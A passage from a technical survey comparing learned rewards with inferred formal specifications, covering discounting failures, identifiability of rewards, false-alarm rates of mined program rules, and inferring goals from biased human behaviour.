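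The researchers then removed the charging tile in the top left corner and kept everything else the same, including the reward and the discount factor. A safe path to a charger still existed, but the path with the highest discounted reward now crossed the lava. At a discount factor of 0.69, a reward five steps later is worth only 16% as much, so a long detour can reduce the discounted reward by more than the penalty for touching lava does. The specification still ranks the safe path above the path through lava.

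A different discount factor would have prevented the failure, but Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue that having a person adjust it for each new environment defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically. The problem may be more general, since Abel and colleagues proved that even when a Markovian reward can express a task in each of several environments, there may be no single Markovian reward that expresses it in all of them.

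The example is only limited evidence about rewards in general. The lava task hardly needs memory, so the failure came from adding up discounted rewards rather than from a missing record of the past. The example is also a single constructed case, and a larger penalty for lava would have fixed it. But large penalties cause another problem when actions can fail. If the reward for reaching the charger is 10 and the penalty for lava is 10,000, a 1% risk of slipping into the lava carries an expected penalty of 100, so the robot will stay where it is until its battery runs out. An agent that maximises its probability of satisfying the specification will accept the risk if there is no safer way to recharge.

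### Adding history to the state

However, a Markovian reward can capture rules that depend on history if we add the relevant facts to the state. For example, if the state includes "wet" and "has recharged while wet", the reward can penalise recharging while wet. Agents use reward machines in this way, and the IRL experiment above already had "wet" as a feature.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reply that the number of states can grow exponentially. Each additional yes-or-no fact can double it, so ten facts can multiply it by 1,024. A person who knows the task can choose the two facts that matter, but a learner still inferring the task doesn't know which to keep.

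The reply is a good argument against recording everything, but not for preferring specifications to rewards. A specification miner also has to identify which facts matter, and in the drying-tile experiment it did so by searching a human-designed grammar. Methods for inferring reward machines solve the same problem and return a reward. The benefit comes from inferring the memory along with the goal, whether the output is a specification or a reward.

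Rewards are harder to combine than specifications. Some methods combine policies into one that is only approximately optimal for each reward. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that these methods limit how far the combined policy can fall short on each reward, but don't guarantee that the agent will stay out of the lava.

But "and" also discards information. If the only charger lies beyond the lava, every trace scores 0 and the specification can't rank any path above another, whereas a sum of rewards still can. Similarly, a robot that has slipped into the lava once has already failed, so the specification gives it no further reason to avoid lava, but a reward that subtracts 1 for every lava tile does. Although "and" has a fixed meaning, the combined specification can still be wrong if its parts are. For example, if the robot has learned a rule that is too strict, the combined specification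 will be too strict as well.

### The cost of goals over unlimited time

An agent may have to pursue an inferred goal in an environment whose transition probabilities it doesn't know. For ordinary discounted rewards, some algorithms have a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee. The user chooses a margin ε and a risk δ, and the algorithm returns a policy within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

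Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL goal allows such a guarantee only if one can always tell within a fixed number of steps whether a trace satisfies it. "Stay safe for two steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never fall into the pit" do not.

We can see why by imagining a room with two buttons. Each press of one button has a probability $p$ of sending the agent to the goal for good, and each press of the other has the same probability of sending it to a pit for good. Otherwise nothing happens. For the formula **F** goal, always pressing the right button succeeds with probability 1 and always pressing the wrong one succeeds with probability 0. Until a press has an effect, the agent can only guess which button is which. The probability that at least one of $N$ presses has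 an effect is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If $p$ is one in a million, 1,000 presses give the agent only a 0.1% chance of finding out. A larger $N$ raises that chance, but for every $N$, a small enough $p$ makes it negligible.

Discounted rewards avoid the problem because they give little weight to the distant future. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and γ = 0.9, even the right button is worth only about 0.00001, so an agent that guesses wrong is still within almost any margin of the optimum. The guarantee holds even if the agent never reaches the goal. Rewards averaged over unlimited time have the same difficulty as LTL, so the difficulty comes from the unlimited time and not from the logic.

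One solution is to give the learner more information about the environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) gives it the *recurrence time*. Every run eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and the recurrence time is the number of steps after which the run has very probably visited every state in that group twice. A trace of this length usually shows what the agent will do forever. Given the recurrence time, the paper's algorithm has a PAC guarantee for every goal that automata on infinite traces can express, which includes all LTL goals. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in the recurrence time, which in the button example grows as $p$ shrinks. Anyone who knows the smallest nonzero transition probability can calculate an upper bound on the recurrence time.

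Other researchers discount LTL itself, which changes what the formulas mean. Shao (2025) explains in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that most methods for learning LTL goals turn the formula into an automaton, combine its states with those of the environment, and construct a reward for the result. An agent with an LTL goal therefore often learns from a reward. Shao adds that the existing methods with optimality guarantees need a great many samples and offer little guidance on choosing their settings.

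The theorem does not apply to a verifier that has a complete model of the system, because such a verifier has no unknown probabilities to learn. It also doesn't affect the specifications that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues infer, since they consider only traces of a fixed length. Their robot has to recharge within a set number of steps, and it has to avoid lava only until the trace ends.

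## What unlimited data leaves undecided

More data reduces estimation errors, but it can't separate two hypotheses that predict the same data. A reward or specification is *partially identifiable* if even unlimited data would leave several candidates. To see which candidates remain, suppose the learner can watch an agent forever and knows exactly how the agent's goal leads to its actions. (The next section considers learners with the wrong behavioural model.)

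### Different rewards, same behaviour

A robot has two states, *off* its charger and *on* it, and two actions, "stay" and "move", which always work. It earns 1 for each step it stays on the charger and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, its best policy is to get on the charger and stay there.

Many other rewards make this policy optimal. Any constant reward makes every policy optimal, as the zero reward did in the corridor example. Multiplying the true reward by 5 multiplies every policy's value by 5, which leaves their order unchanged. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions another extreme solution, which rewards the agent only for the action it usually takes in each state.

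In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a less obvious change, *potential shaping*. We give each state $s$ a number Φ(s), its potential, and add the discounted potential of the next state while subtracting that of the current one:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

For the robot, let Φ(off) = 0 and Φ(on) = −10.

| Step | True reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
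| Stay off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Get on | 0 | 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9 | −9 |
| Stay on | 1 | 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 | 2 |
| Get off | 0 | 0.9 × 0 + 10 = 10 | 10 |

The shaped reward charges the robot for getting on and pays it for getting off, which looks like the opposite of the original goal. But the values of the robot's four policies are:

| Policy | True value from *off* | Shaped value from *off* | True value from *on* | Shaped value from *on* |
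|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get on and stay on | 9 | 9 | 10 | 20 |
| Never move | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Always move | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Get off and stay off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Shaping leaves every policy's value from *off* unchanged and raises every policy's value from *on* by 10, so the policies keep their order. Any potential preserves the order, because each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted one step later. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and the agent can't influence that.

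The shaping subtracts 9 from the robot's reward when it gets on the charger, adds 1 for each step it stays there, and adds 10 when it leaves. At a discount factor of 0.9, these changes cancel exactly, so the shaping doesn't affect any decision.

### What different data determine

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows which changes to a reward are undetectable in each of several kinds of data. The analysis assumes unlimited data and a fixed, known environment.

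A noisily rational agent reveals more about its reward than an optimal one. Suppose the robot chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, where $Q$ is the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. When it is off the charger, it then gets on 71% of the time, and when it is on, it stays on 87% of the time. Doubling the reward would raise these figures to 86% and 98%, and the zero reward would make both 50%, so an observer who knows how noisy the robot is can tell the three rewards apart.

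Shaping remains invisible because it changes the values of all the actions in a state by the same amount. Cao and colleagues count the degrees of freedom left when rewards depend only on the state and action. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ numbers but the policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, which leaves $n$ numbers free, one potential per state. The robot has four rewards and two independent probabilities, so two are left free.

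If a reward also depends on the next state, we can infer only its average over an action's possible outcomes from behaviour. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 in both states has the same effect as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other. Skalse and colleagues call changes that preserve this average *S′-redistribution*, shortened to "redistribution" in the table below.

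| Data | What remains undecided |
|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal agent | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state |
| Policy of a noisily rational agent | Shaping and redistribution |
| Exact total reward of each complete trace | Shaping with a potential of zero in every starting state, and rewards for steps that no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of complete traces | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and rewards for steps that no run can reach |
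| Noisy comparisons of trace fragments | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of trace fragments | Scale and the rewards for impossible steps, and in some environments more |

In the comparisons, a person judges which of two traces or fragments is better. A judge who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who doesn't. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3. An error-free judge reveals only their order, which would be the same if the best outcome were worth 1.5. But the difference matters to an agent choosing between a guaranteed 1 and an even chance of the best or worst outcome. That gamble is worth 1.5 on average if the best outcome is worth 3, but only 0.75 if it is worth 1.5.

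In the noise model that Skalse and colleagues use, a judge prefers the best outcome to the worst 95% of the time if the best is worth 3 more, and 82% of the time if it is worth 1.5 more. Unlimited comparisons would reveal the percentage, but the size of the gap can be calculated from it only if the judge's mistakes follow this exact pattern.

### Rules that no trace can separate

Unlimited data can also fail to determine a specification. If two rules agree on every trace that an environment permits, no data from that environment can distinguish them. Gold's theorem concerned learners without negative examples, but this problem remains even if every permitted trace is correctly labeled.

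Demonstrations can't distinguish between rules that agree on $T$ either. In the maximum entropy method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, a rule's likelihood depends on which demonstrations satisfy it and how often random actions would satisfy it. Both quantities are the same for two rules that agree on $T$, so only the prior can favour one of them. For example, "recharge" and "recharge and avoid lava" have the same likelihood in a world without lava.

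The number of such rules can be very large. With four tile colours, there are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, possible colour sequences of ten steps. Without red lava tiles, only $3^{10}$, or 59,049, can occur. A rule could allow or forbid each of the other 989,527 sequences independently, so $2^{989{,}527}$ rules agree on every sequence that can occur without lava. A reward with one weight per colour leaves only the weight for red undecided. Restricting rules to a small grammar also reduces the number of candidates, but the restriction is an assumption and adds no evidence about lava.

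Specifications avoid two of the ambiguities of rewards. Their values on whole traces are fixed at 0 and 1, so they can't be rescaled or have another term added to them. If someone labels every trace in $T$ correctly, the labels completely determine the specification on $T$.

Demonstrations can leave more undecided than labels. Under a rule that allows everything or a rule that forbids everything, the agent gains nothing by choosing one action over another, so its expected behaviour is the same. When outcomes depend on chance, redistribution causes a similar ambiguity, here with verdicts in place of rewards. Suppose one button turns on a red or a blue light with equal probability, and another button does nothing. An agent that wants a red light and an agent that wants a blue light will both press the first button, equally often if they are equally rational.

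### When the ambiguity matters

These ambiguities are often harmless if the learner uses the result in the environment where it collected the data. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that for a noisily rational agent, every reward that fits the agent's policy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. For an optimal agent, a reward that fits has the same best policies but may rank the others differently, which matters if training stops before it finds a best policy.

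The result for optimal agents assumes that the agent sometimes takes each of its best actions. Without this assumption, the zero reward fits any behaviour, and a robot trained on it could do anything, even in the original environment.

A change in the discount factor can make shaping harmful. Suppose a learner infers the shaped reward for the charging robot and uses it with γ = 0.5. Getting on the charger and staying there is worth 1 under the true reward but −9 + 0.5 × 4 = −7 under the shaped reward. The robot therefore stays off, because the later rewards are discounted too heavily to offset the initial −9. With Φ(on) = −100, lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89 is enough to keep the robot off the charger.

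Redistribution becomes harmful when the dynamics change. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. Here are two rewards that an observer could not tell apart on this grid:

| Actual move | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
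| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Under both rewards, trying to go right earns 1 on average, trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. If the grid stops being slippery, the agent always moves in the direction it tries, so it goes right under reward A and left under reward B.

To measure how serious this can be, Skalse and Abate use a distance between rewards that is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and at most 1. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that comparing reward values directly would be misleading. The robot's true and shaped rewards differ by as much as 10 but rank every policy the same, whereas rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for staying on the charger are almost equal but rank policies in opposite orders.

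They proved that after any change in the dynamics, however small, some rewards that fit the original data are at the maximum distance from each other. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, as long as actions affect what happens next. These worst-case results show that the data can't rule out a disastrous reward, but a method biased toward simple rewards may seldom return one, particularly if the true reward is simple.

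Allowing only rewards that depend on the state and action rules out redistribution, but part of the problem remains. In the charging example, the robot would then lose the 9 for trying to get on, whether or not it succeeded. If the charger's door began to stick and only one attempt in four worked, the robot would stop trying, although trying would still be better under the true reward.

A specification inferred from labels is less sensitive to such changes than one inferred from demonstrations. Making the grid less slippery changes the probabilities of traces but creates no new ones, so labels for all the old traces still cover every possible trace. The ambiguity matters only when new traces become possible, for example because the new world contains lava. With demonstrations, ambiguity can matter even without new traces. If the button from the earlier example starts to produce only red lights,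 the rules "get a red light" and "get a blue light" require different behaviour.

### Learning from several environments

Observing behavior under the changes that make ambiguity harmful also provides evidence to reduce it. If we could watch the charging robot at a discount factor of 0.5 as well as 0.9, we would see it prefer to get on the charger, which the shaped reward does not predict.

Cao and colleagues proved that observing two noisily rational agents with the same reward can identify that reward up to an added constant. The agents must have different discount factors or live in environments that differ enough. We can check this for the charging robot. A potential Φ that is invisible at 0.9 must also look like some potential Ψ at 0.5. For the two "stay" actions, this requires

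$$(0.9-1)\,\Phi(s) = (0.5-1)\,\Psi(s),$$

so Ψ is 0.2 times Φ in both states. For getting on the charger, it requires

$$0.9\,\Phi(\text{on}) - \Phi(\text{off}) = 0.5 \times 0.2\,\Phi(\text{on}) - 0.2\,\Phi(\text{off}),$$

which simplifies to Φ(on) = Φ(off). The only shaping left is one that adds the same constant to every reward.

In practice, the two settings should not be too similar. Cao and colleagues note that the equations can become poorly conditioned, so small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward. It may also be hard to find two agents that differ in patience but want exactly the same thing. Watching one agent in two environments avoids that difficulty.

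A deadline can provide similar information within a single environment. Suppose the robot acts for only two steps, the same reward function applies at both, and we know the reward it receives at the end. On the last step, its choices reveal how much it prefers one action to another in the same state. One step earlier, they also reveal how much it values being on the charger for the last step. This links the rewards in the two states and determines the reward function up to a constant.

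*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition, based on the rank of a matrix, for a set of experts to identify the reward. The paper also gives conditions under which the data are enough to train an optimal agent for a particular new environment, even if they don't identify the reward.

If the learner can design the environments itself, it needs few of them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a logarithmic number of experiments can recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible if the learner can choose any dynamics for a fixed set of states and actions. They also found that a greedy choice is close to the best in the more realistic case where the learner must choose from a given list of environments.

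More environments also help distinguish between specifications. A world with lava adds traces that satisfy "recharge" but violate "recharge and avoid lava". Sometimes a second demonstration in the same environment is enough, as in Chou and colleagues' example of a robot that must visit two regions in order.

### Acting on an incomplete answer

A learner that can't get more data still has to choose among the remaining candidates. Most reward learning methods return an arbitrary reward that fits the data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead choose the answer whose worst possible error is smallest.

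In their example, a person called Alice assigns values to three objects on a road, and the learner has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the rewards that fit the data give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The method returns the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Picking any one of the fitting rewards could give an answer that is wrong by as much as 1.64. The range also includes negative numbers, so the data don't rule out that Alice prefers steering left.

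In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) apply similar caution to hand-written rewards. A designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, without thinking of lava. The training world has no lava, so a reward that penalises it would have produced the same behaviour there, and their method treats both rewards as plausible. In a new world with lava, a robot that optimised the written reward drove through the lava, while one that planned for the worst case among the plausible rewards went around it. The cautious robot had not learned that lava was dangerous, and it might also have avoided a harmless new surface.

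If the hypothesis class contains all possible rules, a robot that tries to satisfy every specification that fits its data can never do anything new, because for each new trace, some rule that fits the data forbids it. As with overfitting, the hypothesis class or the prior has to exclude such rules.

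## When the observed behaviour is wrong

A rule that fits every trace describes what a system does, but concluding that the system *should* behave that way requires a further premise. Miners assume that common behaviour is correct. IRL assumes that the agent is roughly rational, so that its actions mostly serve its goals. Both premises allow for occasional mistakes, but consistent mistakes are harder to handle, such as a bug that every program shares or a bias that affects all of a person's decisions.

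### Descriptions and norms

Suppose that whenever a read fails, the file program exits without closing the file. A miner can infer the rule "after a failed read, no `close` follows". This is an accurate description of the program, but it is wrong as a norm, because the program should close the file. How much that matters depends on the use:

| Use of the rule | What the rule has to capture | Effect of a bug that occurs in every trace |
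|---|---|---|
| Checking a new version against the old one | What the old version did | Fixing the bug raises an alarm |
| Detecting anomalies, such as intrusions | What is usual | The bug raises no alarm, but unusual events still do |
| Verification | What is required | The verifier approves the bug and may reject correct code |
| Training an agent | What is wanted | The agent learns to repeat the bug |

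The first two uses need only a description, while the last two need a norm. Some descriptive uses start from behaviour known to be wrong. Mashhadi and Hemmati (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Practicality of Specification Mining Algorithms*, mined state machines from executions that triggered known bugs in a commercial drone autopilot. They hoped that a compact model of the faulty behaviour would help developers find the cause. The attempt failed because 75% of the mining runs exceeded their time or memory limits, and the models from the other runs lacked the variable values that developers needed for debugging.

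### Bugs as deviations from the majority

*Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) applied the premise of specification mining to the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems. It analysed paths through the source code instead of recorded runs, and used two kinds of evidence.

Code that contradicts itself is suspect, even when nobody knows which of its assumptions is right. For example, if a function uses a pointer and then checks whether the pointer is null (points to nothing), either the check is unnecessary or the earlier use could crash the system.

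The other kind is statistical. Suppose a candidate rule applies in $n$ places and the code follows it in $e$ of them. Engler and colleagues rank violations by

$$z = \frac{e/n - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

usually with $p_0 = 0.9$. If the code releases a lock in 999 of 1,000 places, $z$ is 10.4 and the one exception is probably a bug. If it does so in 9 of 10 places, $z$ is 0.

| Error | Evidence | Real bugs | False alarms |
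|---|---|---|---|
| Using a pointer after finding it null | Contradiction | 79 | 26 |
| Using a pointer, then checking whether it is null | Contradiction | 102 | 4 |
| Using a function's result without checking for failure | Statistics | 195 | 37 |
| Using memory after releasing it | Statistics | 23 | 11 |
| Calling one function of a pair without the other | Statistics | 23 | 11 |

The researchers usually read ranked warnings from the top and stopped when false alarms became too frequent, so the full lists probably contain a higher proportion of false alarms than the parts they read.

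The statistical method that Engler and colleagues use depends on the premise that "Programmers are usually right." Suppose the code fails to release a lock in 995 of the 1,000 places where it should. The correct rule then has a $z$ of −94. Engler and colleagues recommend also scoring the opposite of a rule, and "never release the lock" would have a $z$ of 10. The method would therefore report the five correct places as bugs.

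Copying code can spread bugs. Engler and colleagues found the same missing lock release in five Linux drivers, and the same use of a pointer before its null check in twenty places. A checker that looks for contradictions can detect the pointer error however many times it is copied, because each copy contradicts itself by using the pointer as if it were valid and then checking whether it is null. A miner given only `open`, `read` and `close` events has no comparable evidence.

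A shared mistake can also look like good practice. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (Shen, Yaseen et al., 2025) describes programs that check whether they may read a file and then open it. Python's documentation warns that this creates a security hole, since an attacker can replace the file between the two steps. If every program in a training set did this, a miner could infer that the check is required. A rule that forbids the pattern exposed the flaw in mycli, a popular database client, in code that reads passwords from a file.

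### Weighting traces by code quality

Even in correct programs, common behaviour need not be required behaviour. Java programs often call `hasNext`, which reports whether a collection has another item, and then fetch the item. But a program may call `hasNext` and fetch nothing. Le Goues and Weimer, in *Measuring Code Quality to Improve Specification Mining*, report that when researchers ran Engler and colleagues' ranking method on a million lines of Java, only 13 of the 2,808 rules it proposed were real. (This figure counts false rules, whereas the table above counts false warnings about particular pieces of code.)

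Le Goues and Weimer suggest that miners do badly partly because they treat all code as equally reliable. Their miner looks for rules of the form "*a* must eventually be followed by *b*" and gives more weight to paths through better code. It estimates quality from seven measures, including how recently the code changed, how much its author had contributed to the project, how readable it is and how often it is likely to run.

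For example, in ptolemy2, a Java modelling program, one real rule is that a program must finish reading after getting read access. Paths that follow the rule have an average predicted frequency of 39%, compared with 4% for paths that break it, which suggests that the violations are mistakes in rarely used code. A false rule with a similar statistical score has the reverse pattern, with 31% for paths that follow it and 58% for paths that break it.

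They tested the miner on 12 Java programs totalling about 1.5 million lines of code. Of the rules it returned, 63% were false, compared with 89% for their earlier miner. A more cautious setting returned one false rule, a rate of 3%, but found about a third as many real rules as the earlier miner. The false rule required a program to commit every database transaction it begins, although the program may cancel the transaction instead.

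Trace quality also affected the earlier miner's results. Of the real rules the miner could find, the best quarter of the traces yielded 65%, a random quarter 43%, and the worst quarter 2%.

Weighting helps if mistakes are concentrated in poor code, but a shared bug in old, stable, frequently used code would get a high weight. The miner treats duplicated code as weaker evidence, though, because 20 copies of a fragment do not reflect 20 independent decisions by programmers. It also learned its weights from rules that people had labelled valid or invalid, so behaviour was not its only source of information about what is required.

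### How often violations are real bugs

*How Good Are the Specs?* (Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues, 2016) tested existing rules for the standard Java library on 200 open-source projects. The researchers monitored the projects' own tests and automatically generated ones, inspected violations by hand, and sent those they considered bugs to the developers. Other researchers had written 182 of the rules from the library's documentation and mined 17 from traces. *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, a follow-up by Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues, repeated the test of hand-written rules on 18 larger projects.

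| Rules | Violations inspected | Real bugs | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 hand-written, 200 projects | 652 | 110 | 82.81% |
| 17 mined, 200 projects | 200 | 4 | 97.89% |
| 161 hand-written, 18 projects | 742 | 97 | 85.95% |

(The rates leave out violations that were too hard to classify.)

The rule that a program must call `hasNext` before fetching an item is a standard example in research papers, but it is one of the least useful. The hand-written version had a false alarm rate of 97.40%, and a similar mined rule had 98.06%. When a list is certain to be non-empty, a program can safely fetch the first item without calling `hasNext`.

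All 17 mined rules came from one group's work, so the study is limited evidence about miners in general. The poor result for hand-written rules is more surprising, because those rules came from documentation rather than common behaviour. A program can break a documented rule without causing harm. A false alarm therefore doesn't prove that a miner analysed the traces incorrectly, and replacing mined rules with hand-written ones wouldn't remove most false alarms.

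The study also reports a shared mistake in joda-time, a mature date and time library, where 33 unit tests retrieved data from an output stream in a way that broke a documented rule. The developers accepted fixes for all 33. A miner trained on those tests alone would have treated the faulty pattern as normal.

Earlier papers had made rule mining look better. Legunsen and colleagues surveyed 17 papers on mining Java rules. Seven gave false alarm rates, which ranged from 0% to 73.9%, and only two had reported the bugs they found to developers.

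Newer studies seldom measure the same thing. Shen and colleagues monitored 73 rules on 1,463 Python projects and found 121 bugs. They reported 93, of which developers confirmed or fixed 44 and rejected 12. *Specula* (2026), which describes an automated model-checking system, reports a higher share, 68 of 89 bugs confirmed so far. Both figures cover only bugs that researchers chose to report, so they do not measure the rules' false alarm rate.

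*Beyond Postconditions* (2025) comes closer. It uses a language model to infer contracts, which state both what a function requires of its inputs and what it guarantees about its result. With these contracts, verifiers detected up to 14 of 31 Python bugs and raised significantly fewer false alarms than with guarantees alone.

Sometimes the behaviour is fine but the combined log is wrong. In *Mine Locally, Verify Globally*, Kekatos, Bruto da Costa and colleagues (2026) used internet traffic from 21 receivers on four continents, whose clocks each started at zero. When they merged the recordings without aligning the clocks, events on different continents appeared to occur within seconds of each other. As a result, the share of events that one mined rule seemed to explain rose by 79.9 percentage points. Separating the recordings in time removed the error. Researchers usually score a mined rule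 on the traces it came from, which would not reveal this kind of error.

### A person who always puts things off

A consistent bias is the IRL counterpart of a shared bug. In an essay on misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and starts on the last one. A rational person who valued the paper more than the effort would write it on the first day, because waiting gains nothing and slightly lowers the reward.

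A bias towards the present explains the delay. Suppose Alice values finishing at 5 and the work itself at −1, and she counts everything after today at half its value. (This is a simple version of *hyperbolic discounting*, which Steinhardt and Evans use.) Working today is worth −1 + 0.5 × 5 = 1.5 to her, while working tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (−1 + 5) = 2. She makes the same comparison every day and waits. On the last day the choice is between 1.5 and nothing, so she works.

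Steinhardt and Evans applied two IRL models to Alice's behaviour. The first assumed that she was optimal apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort of writing it. More days of waiting would have made this error worse. When she did the work, the model treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

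A wrong model of what the agent knows can cause similar mistakes. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes the person knew it was closed may conclude that they wanted a walk. Long-term plans can also mislead a learner. Suppose a person does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal but a few errors about the plan may predict fewer, so choosing the model with the best predictions can select the wrong goal.

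### Can simplicity separate goals from biases?

Steinhardt and Evans handled Alice's case by adding the right bias to the model. A more ambitious approach is to infer people's biases and goals together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that this can't be done from behaviour alone, even if the learner prefers simple explanations.

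They divide an agent into a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns rewards into policies. A pair $(p, R)$ explains the policy π if $p(R) = \pi$. The argument runs as follows:

1. The learner observes only the policy, and the planner could be anything. Every reward is then possible, because for any $R$ there is a planner that turns it into π.
2. The learner tries to choose between the pairs by simplicity. It measures the complexity $K$ of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it.
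3. Every pair that fits contains the policy, since running $p$ on $R$ produces π. Therefore $K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + c$ for some constant $c$.
4. A short program can also turn the policy into an absurd pair that fits. The complexity of the absurd pair is therefore at most $K(\pi) + c'$ for another constant $c'$.

It follows that no explanation, including the true one, can be simpler than the absurd ones by more than $c + c'$. For Alice, the absurd explanations include these:

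| Planner | Reward | What Alice wants |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a fixed list of actions | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Choose the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action she takes, 0 for the alternatives | To delay exactly as she did |
| Choose the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action she takes, 0 for the alternatives | The opposite of what she did |

Armstrong and Mindermann expect the true explanation to be more complex than these, because it also has to specify which of Alice's actions were mistakes. Watching her in more environments can resolve some of the reward ambiguities in the previous section, but it doesn't help here, because the same three constructions work for her behaviour in any number of environments.

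Because constants matter in practice, the true explanation might still be the shortest in a particular programming language. But somebody would have to choose that language. Even then, simplicity would barely distinguish an Alice who pursues her goals from one who has the opposite goals and always acts against them, since turning one explanation into the other takes only two changes of sign.

Another reply rejects the first premise by allowing only planners with a few known biases, as Steinhardt and Evans do. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such restrictions, which they call *normative assumptions*, can work, but argue that observation alone cannot supply them. Like Gold's theorem, their result concerns learners with a very broad hypothesis class and does not prevent learning with a suitably restricted class.

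We could also ask Alice whether she regrets the delay, but her answers are part of her behaviour, so absurd explanations can fit them too unless we assume people usually describe their goals honestly. The theorem wouldn't cover data about her brain, which go beyond her policy, but someone would still have to decide which mental processes count as goals. People do infer each other's goals with some success, which is compatible with the argument if they share assumptions about how human minds work.

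### Which modelling errors are tolerable

*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* argues that no behavioural model will be perfectly accurate, and that IRL is worth pursuing only if a mostly accurate model leads to a mostly accurate reward. To study this, Skalse and Abate consider a learner with unlimited data that assumes one behavioural model while the agent follows another. The learner is *robust* to the error if the reward it infers is still equivalent to the true one for the purpose at hand.

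Assuming the wrong noise level is harmless. Suppose an agent chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where β is 2, but the learner assumes β is 1. The learner will infer a reward twice as large as the true one, which ranks all policies in the same order.

If the learner only needs to find the best policies, it can tolerate much more error in its model of the agent. It can safely assume noisy rationality as long as the agent's most likely actions in each state are exactly the best ones, however it chooses among the others. Alice does not meet this condition, because her most likely action on each of the first eight days is a mistake.

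Errors about the discount factor or the environment's dynamics are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate proved that the standard models aren't robust to such errors, however small, because of the shaping and redistribution described in the previous section.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred goal. If the charging robot is noisily rational, it stays on its charger 50.05% of the time when it earns 0.001 for each step it stays, and 49.98% of the time when it earns −0.001. An error of less than a tenth of a percentage point is therefore enough to mistake one goal for its opposite. Skalse and Abate proved a general result of this kind for models in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward.

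These are worst cases. A robot with almost no preference about charging is easy to misread, but one that stays on the charger 87% of the time is hard to misread unless the error is much larger.

### Comparing the remedies

All the remedies add information that the behaviour does not contain, but they handle the two hard cases differently:

| Remedy | A bug that every program shares | A person with a consistent bias |
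|---|---|---|
| Expert inspection | Works if the expert understands the rule and knows what the program should do | Requires judging the reward and the assumed bias together |
| Labels or queries | One correct label on a faulty trace refutes a rule that allows it | Helps if the bias doesn't affect the answers as well |
| An explicit model of error | Fails if the model assumes rare, independent mistakes | Works if the model includes the right bias |

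Labels are the most direct source of norms, but they take a lot of time to produce. Legunsen and colleagues estimate that they spent 1,200 hours on the 852 violations in their main study, or almost an hour and a half each, including writing reports to developers. Labels also depend on who provides them. In the follow-up study, the researchers submitted fixes for 75 violations they had classified as real bugs. At the time of writing, developers had accepted 13 and rejected 16. Tests that developers have already written are a less laborious source of norms, and *FlyCatcher* (2026) uses them to generate checks for running programs.

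Expert inspection has been part of specification mining since the X11 experiment of Ammons and colleagues. Researchers often give readability as a reason to prefer formulas to learned rewards, but there is little evidence that people who read a formula judge it correctly.

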